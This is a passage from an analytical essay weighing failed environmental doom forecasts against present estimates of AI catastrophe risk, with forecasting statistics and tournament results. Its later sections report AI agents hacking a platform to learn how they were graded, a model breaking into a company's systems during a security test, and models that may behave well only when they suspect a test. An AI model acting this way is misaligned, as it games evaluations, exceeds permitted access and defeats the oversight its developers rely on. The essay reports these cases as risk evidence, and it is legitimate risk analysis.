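This is a poor answer because the man who gave it had specified "in the 1970s". But people who forecast doom do sometimes concede that they were wrong, as Brand did. In an interview quoted by Cafe Hayek (2007), he recalled expecting the 1973 energy crisis to put police on the streets by Christmas, and said he loves "to be busted" for apocalyptic claims that turn out wrong. He thought his mistake was assuming that complex systems are more brittle than they are.

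The Pessimists Archive writer asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit a mistake, and answers that he never will. Only some of the people who warn about AI give dates, as the claims below show. Several of these claims come from *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026), and Scott Alexander's estimate comes from *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026).

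| Who | Claim | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris, safety researcher | Maybe a 20 percent chance that misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | On the current path, an AI will match the research staff of an AI lab | End of 2027 |
| AI developers, according to Coxon | AI could kill everyone | End of the decade |
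| Hubinger | More than a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans | 2036 |
| Alexander, blogger | Between a one in five and a one in three chance that AI wipes out humanity | No date |
| Yudkowsky | Superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone | No date; someone has to build it first |

Even the AI warnings that give a date are harder to refute than Ehrlich's predictions, because most of them are probabilities. Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can announce that they were "90 percent right". Hubinger puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. If a sceptic puts it at 0.1 percent, a decade without catastrophe would favour the sceptic only slightly, because that outcome has a probability of 99.9 percent on the sceptic's view and 90 percent on Hubinger's.

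A series of such claims is easier to test. If Shlegeris put the risk at 20 percent every year for ten years and nothing happened, his estimates would imply that this outcome had about an 11 percent chance, and people could reasonably stop listening to him. This partly answers Brand's question, because the higher the risk someone claims each year, the fewer years without the event it takes to count against them.

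Forecasts about the steps before a catastrophe are better still, because people will be alive to notice if they fail. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can do the work of a lab's researchers in 2027. If 2028 arrives without it, the group's forecast will have been wrong. Its best-known publication, *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker mocks the 2027 date by pointing out that it was about six weeks away when he wrote, but the forecasters never gave 2027 as the year in which humanity would die. It was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and their median estimates for its arrival ranged from 2028 to 2032, as Palladium reports.

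The complaint fits Yudkowsky better. He deliberately avoids giving dates, and his main claim is a conditional forecast, so no number of years without superhuman AI will count against it. He did once say that children conceived in 2022 have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which most of them will reach around 2028, but their reaching it would not prove him wrong. Landau-Taylor makes a similar point about careful writers, who speak only of possible scenarios and so are "never publicly proven wrong". A reader can reasonably give less weight to a warning that only the disaster itself could test.

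However, a forecaster's stubbornness is better evidence about the forecaster than about the danger. Novella wrote on The NESS that Ehrlich's earlier errors were cause for scepticism about his later claims but did not make those claims false. Similarly, a forecaster's refusal to name a date is cause for scepticism but does not make the warning false.

### The harm done by false alarms

Alongside his warnings in *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich suggested sterilising all Indian men with three or more children, with the help of American helicopters and surgical instruments, and called it "coercion in a good cause". Jerusalem Demsas (2026) writes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the Indian government sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, and that officials sometimes made ration cards depend on having the operation. The Washington Examiner gives an estimate of 6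 million men in a single year, after the government had suspended civil liberties and police had begun rounding men up. The figures are compatible because the smaller one leaves out women.

Ehrlich's share of the blame is less clear. The Examiner traces India's programme to his book, but India had run a national family planning programme since 1952, sixteen years before he published it. Many governments and aid agencies feared overpopulation, and Ehrlich was the most outspoken about it. He still deserves some blame for helping to make coercion respectable.

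The link to China is weaker. The Pessimists Archive writer says that China adopted Ehrlich's ideas and that this led to the one-child policy. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced part of the policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist who met European population modellers in 1978 and brought home methods related to those of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that warned of exhausted resources and rising pollution. Other scholars think this gives Song too much credit, because the Communist Party had been pressing couples to have fewer children since the early 1970s and its leaders had their own economic reasons. Western alarm may have contributed on either account, but Ehrlich was at most a distant influence.

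So false alarms can do terrible harm, and critics of AI warnings are right to ask what damage the proposed remedies would do. The Pessimists Archive writer argues that even a six-month pause in training powerful models, which Elon Musk and others called for in 2023, would kill people by delaying drugs that AI could help discover. Lewis expects that turning today's AI principles into law would slow economic growth and hurt the poor more than the rich.

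Ignoring a true warning can also do great harm, as one of Lewis's own examples shows. His list of failed forecasts includes a pundit's warning from 2019 that tens of millions would die quickly in the next pandemic. Lewis answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. That is roughly the number of deaths that governments officially reported, but many countries tested few people and recorded deaths badly. Researchers therefore also estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect from earlier years. The World Health Organization put these at about 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021 alone, and when it declared the emergency over in May 2023, its director-general said the true toll was at least 20 million. The pundit's forecast, made a year or less before the pandemic began, was about right.

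Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts was a real threat to whole societies until governments dismantled many of their weapons. Mueller approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". Both men were arguing against alarm, but their examples suggest that some alarming technologies deserve a response.

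There are also economic reasons to expect markets and governments acting on their own to do too little about extinction risks. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), which uses advanced AI as its first case study, gives two. Future generations would gain most from survival but can't pay for it today, and a country that spends money on reducing the danger shares the benefit with every country that doesn't.

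But large stakes alone can't settle the matter, because Ehrlich reasoned from them too. He justified forced surgery by his belief that hundreds of millions of lives depended on population control. The Indian programme did so much harm because the operations were usually permanent and officials forced them on people who had little power to refuse. A six-month pause in training has real drawbacks, but a government could end it early if the fear proved mistaken. Yudkowsky's proposal to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike is much closer to Ehrlich's helicopters, since a mistaken strike could kill people and start a war. An airstrike would therefore need far stronger evidence than a pause.

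## How much should the failed predictions lower the estimated risk from AI?

### Choosing a comparison

Critics who compare Coxon or Yudkowsky to Ehrlich are using a group of past warnings, called a reference class, to judge a new one. The base rate is the share of warnings in the class that came true, so if 2 of 100 did, it is 2 percent. Someone who knew nothing else about the new warning could sensibly start from that figure. But a warning about AI belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates differ.

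| Reference class | Warnings that failed | Warnings that came true |
|---|---|---|
| The world will end | Centuries of religious prophecies | None |
| A great many people will die | Ehrlich's famines | A second world war; a pandemic that kills tens of millions |
| A new technology will do serious harm | Video games turning children violent | Leaded petrol; CFCs and the ozone layer |

Nobody has ever correctly predicted the end of the world, so the base rate in the broadest class is zero. Warnings of mass death have done better. Many people in the 1930s foresaw another great war in Europe, and the pundit on Lewis's list was roughly right about a pandemic. Some warnings about technology have also been right. Doctors warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison the public, though oil companies kept selling it for another half-century. In 1974 two chemists correctly warned that CFCs,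 gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer.

The technology cases are closest to AI in subject, and they suggest that a profitable product can do harm for decades after someone points the harm out. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI could kill billions, because none of those products came close to killing a large part of humanity.

People who fear AI often compare it to what happened to other animals once humans became smarter than them. This comparison is no more neutral than the one with Ehrlich's failed famine predictions. It is a single case, and it assumes that AI systems will behave like a rival species, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

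The blogger Scott Alexander answered the track-record argument in 2024, after a Twitter thread compared fear of AI to old fears of coffee. He pointed out that people have also worried about things that did happen, and have ignored dangers until they had done great damage. His examples include tobacco, leaded petrol, global warming and the painkiller OxyContin. Anyone who uses past false alarms as a rule of thumb for dismissing new warnings has to count both false alarms and ignored dangers, and show that false alarms are more common. Alexander thought nobody had done this count and that it might be impossible.

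Alexander applied the same standard to an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had always enjoyed the story, but he came to see that one expert's mistake about atoms is no better evidence about superhuman AI than the coffee example is.

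This answers anyone who argues from a handful of false alarms. Landau-Taylor's argument is harder to dismiss because he describes a cycle that several scares went through, but he too would need to count the fears that began the same way and proved justified.

*The Doomers Were Right*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, argues that many of the warnings people now laugh at were accurate. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and writing probably did weaken people's memories, as Socrates feared. Kings distrusted coffee houses because they thought people would plot revolutions in them, and people did. Later generations preferred what they got in exchange, or never knew what they had lost. This is a fair reply to mockery of old fears, but it doesn't defend the Earth Day forecasts, because the famines Ehrlich predicted never came.

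### What a list of failures can show

One version of the track-record argument is reasonable. If someone drew warnings at random from fifty years of newspapers and found that nearly all had failed, readers would have good reason to doubt the next one.

There is also reason to expect that result, because editors and talk-show hosts like alarming guests. If a hundred scientists make honest forecasts, with errors in both directions, the public will mostly hear from the few who erred furthest towards disaster. Coxon's post spread very widely, and a post saying that AI will probably be fine would not have. So a reader can discount famous warnings without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

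Perry's list isn't a random sample, though, because Bailey went looking for failures and Perry reused what he found. If people made 200 alarming forecasts around 1970 and half came true, Bailey would still have had 100 failures to choose from. The list could look the same whether 1 percent or 50 percent of the forecasts came true, so it is almost useless for estimating that rate. At least one warning from the period, about carbon dioxide, was correct.

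Suppose, generously, that the 18 items were a random sample of independent warnings and that none came true. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes and n the number of cases. It assumes that every base rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before anyone looked. Here it gives (0 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 5 percent. This estimate is very uncertain, because a base rate of 15 percent would still produce 18 failures in a row about one time in twenty. The usual 95 percent upper limit is therefore about 15 percent.

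The predictions aren't independent either. Ehrlich made six of them, Watt three and Commoner two, and many assume that population or pollution would keep growing as before. If the 18 predictions count as only five independent ones, Laplace's rule gives 1/7, or about 14 percent, and the upper limit rises to 45 percent.

These figures illustrate how little a short list could establish even if Perry had compiled it fairly; they are not estimates of AI risk. To reach 0.1 percent by Laplace's rule, a critic would need 998 independent failures and no successes. The rule starts from a 50 percent chance, and a sceptic could reasonably start much lower, since few people would call catastrophe that likely before seeing any evidence. But the low estimate would then come from the sceptic's starting point, and the 18 failures would barely change it.

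A record of bad forecasting should at most cancel the effect that experts' warnings had on someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone would have put the risk of AI catastrophe at 2 percent, but raised it to 10 percent on hearing that experts were worried. If this person concludes from the failed Earth Day predictions that such warnings are worthless, the estimate should go back to 2 percent. It shouldn't go lower unless experts are less likely to warn when a danger is real than when it isn't, and none of the critics argues that. The failed predictions should therefore lower the estimate much more for someone whose only reason for concern was Coxon's post than for someone who was worried by tests of the models.

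### Forecasts that nobody could record

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Survivors will therefore always find that every past forecast of extinction failed, however great the danger was. This distortion is called observation selection.

Observation selection does not excuse the famine forecasts, because if starvation had killed 200 million people a year in the 1970s, billions of others would have been alive to write about it. It also applies to only some of the outcomes that count as AI catastrophe here. People could live through a disaster that killed a third of humanity, or a permanent loss of control to AI, and remember who had predicted it.

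Even for extinction, philosophers disagree about how much the effect matters. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that it casts an "anthropic shadow" over the geological record, because humans could not have evolved on a planet where the worst asteroid strikes or eruptions had happened recently. In their simplest model, a disaster happens with probability P, and humans still appear after it with probability Q. The disaster then occurs in a share PQ/(1 − P + PQ) of the histories that contain humans. If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, that share is about 9 percent, so people who estimated the disaster's probability from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

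The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. His objection is easiest to see if survival itself counts as evidence. In the model, the probability that the disaster never happens and people are there to find a clean record is 1 − P, which does not depend on Q. A clean record then favours a low risk as strongly as common sense suggests. If human existence is instead taken as given and Q is close to zero, the record was bound to be clean, so it is almost no evidence about the risk.

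The dispute currently makes little difference to the estimated risk from AI. Even if Thomas is right, highly capable AI has existed for only a few years, and a few safe years can rule out only a high annual risk.

### What would correct a mistake with AI?

It is more useful to ask why the disasters predicted in 1970 didn't happen. With metals, higher prices relieved scarcity over several years, whether or not anyone believed Brown. Anyone who expects AI catastrophe to be averted in the same way needs to explain what would reduce the risk as higher prices reduced scarcity.

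*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive, any one of which would be enough. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough to be dangerous, or governments could ban further development. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that don't. If each way had a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the risk would be about 6 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, and an optimist would have to give reasons for the chance assigned to each. A technical barrier is the only one of the four that would work without anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe, as prices did with the shortages predicted in 1970.

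Events in the summer of 2026 support the argument for gradual correction, in which companies respond to AI failures while they are still small. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic afterwards reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

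In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call their position a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They have long argued that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. If they are right, people will have many chances to learn from accidents before one is catastrophic.

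The case against lowering the estimate rests partly on how long it can take to discover and disclose AI incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a case in which a Claude model broke into a real company's systems in January during a security test. Anthropic discovered this in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. According to the anniversary post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May, and the company told the public at the end of July.

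Delays like these matter more when the technology is changing quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the working time a skilled person needs. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the length nearly quadruples in the seven months between Anthropic's incident and its discovery.

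But Watt's oil forecast shows the risk of extending such curves. The best public models now manage tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. Three more years at the same pace would bring them to tasks that take about 14 working years, and anyone who predicts that needs a reason to think the growth won't slow. One possible obstacle is work where success is hard to check, on which models did much worse in METR's tests. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

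AI also differs from metals in that scarcity slowed the metal consumption that caused it, whereas better AI helps researchers build better AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November study of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. The range is wide and a bottleneck could still exist, but nothing in this process yet limits AI progress the way rising prices limited copper use.

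METR doesn't think that catastrophe is imminent. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models as of July was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and its success in training models to behave, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again put the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These reviews are reassuring about 2026 but less so about later years, because AI companies are working to make their models more capable.

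Unlike a copper shortage, an AI system might also resist attempts to correct it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, small accidents that developers could learn from would be rarer, but large ones would be no less likely. Nobody has shown that current models hide dangerous aims in this way, but a model that did could defeat the tests meant to reveal it.

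Outsiders are also less able to check the claims than they were in 1970. Maddox could answer Ehrlich with published figures on harvests and population. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

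### Forecasters chosen in advance

One way to avoid the preference for alarming guests is to choose forecasters before hearing their views. The Forecasting Research Institute did roughly this in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were mainly specialists in particular risks. The participants made forecasts, argued over them in teams for several months, and revised them.

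| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI specialists (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.4% | 3% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters. Some participants complained afterwards that the people most worried about AI knew little about how it works, and others that the superforecasters had barely engaged with the case for concern. Specialists may also have chosen their field because they were already worried. Superforecasters don't have that bias, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has tested them on forecasts that run to 2100.

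In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that had come due. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This weakens the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk to the extent that they relied on slow progress. It doesn't show that the specialists' fears are justified, because an AI can excel at mathematics without being dangerous, and participants who scored well were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

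Forecasters of AI progress have lately tended to underestimate it, the opposite of the error made by the forecasters of 1970, though not always by as much as they thought. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best models would manage 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original guess, although METR had switched to a harder set of tasks.

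The institute followed up the tournament in 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of very bad outcomes, the medians were about 40 and 30 percent. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could go badly wrong, but expected it to take much longer.
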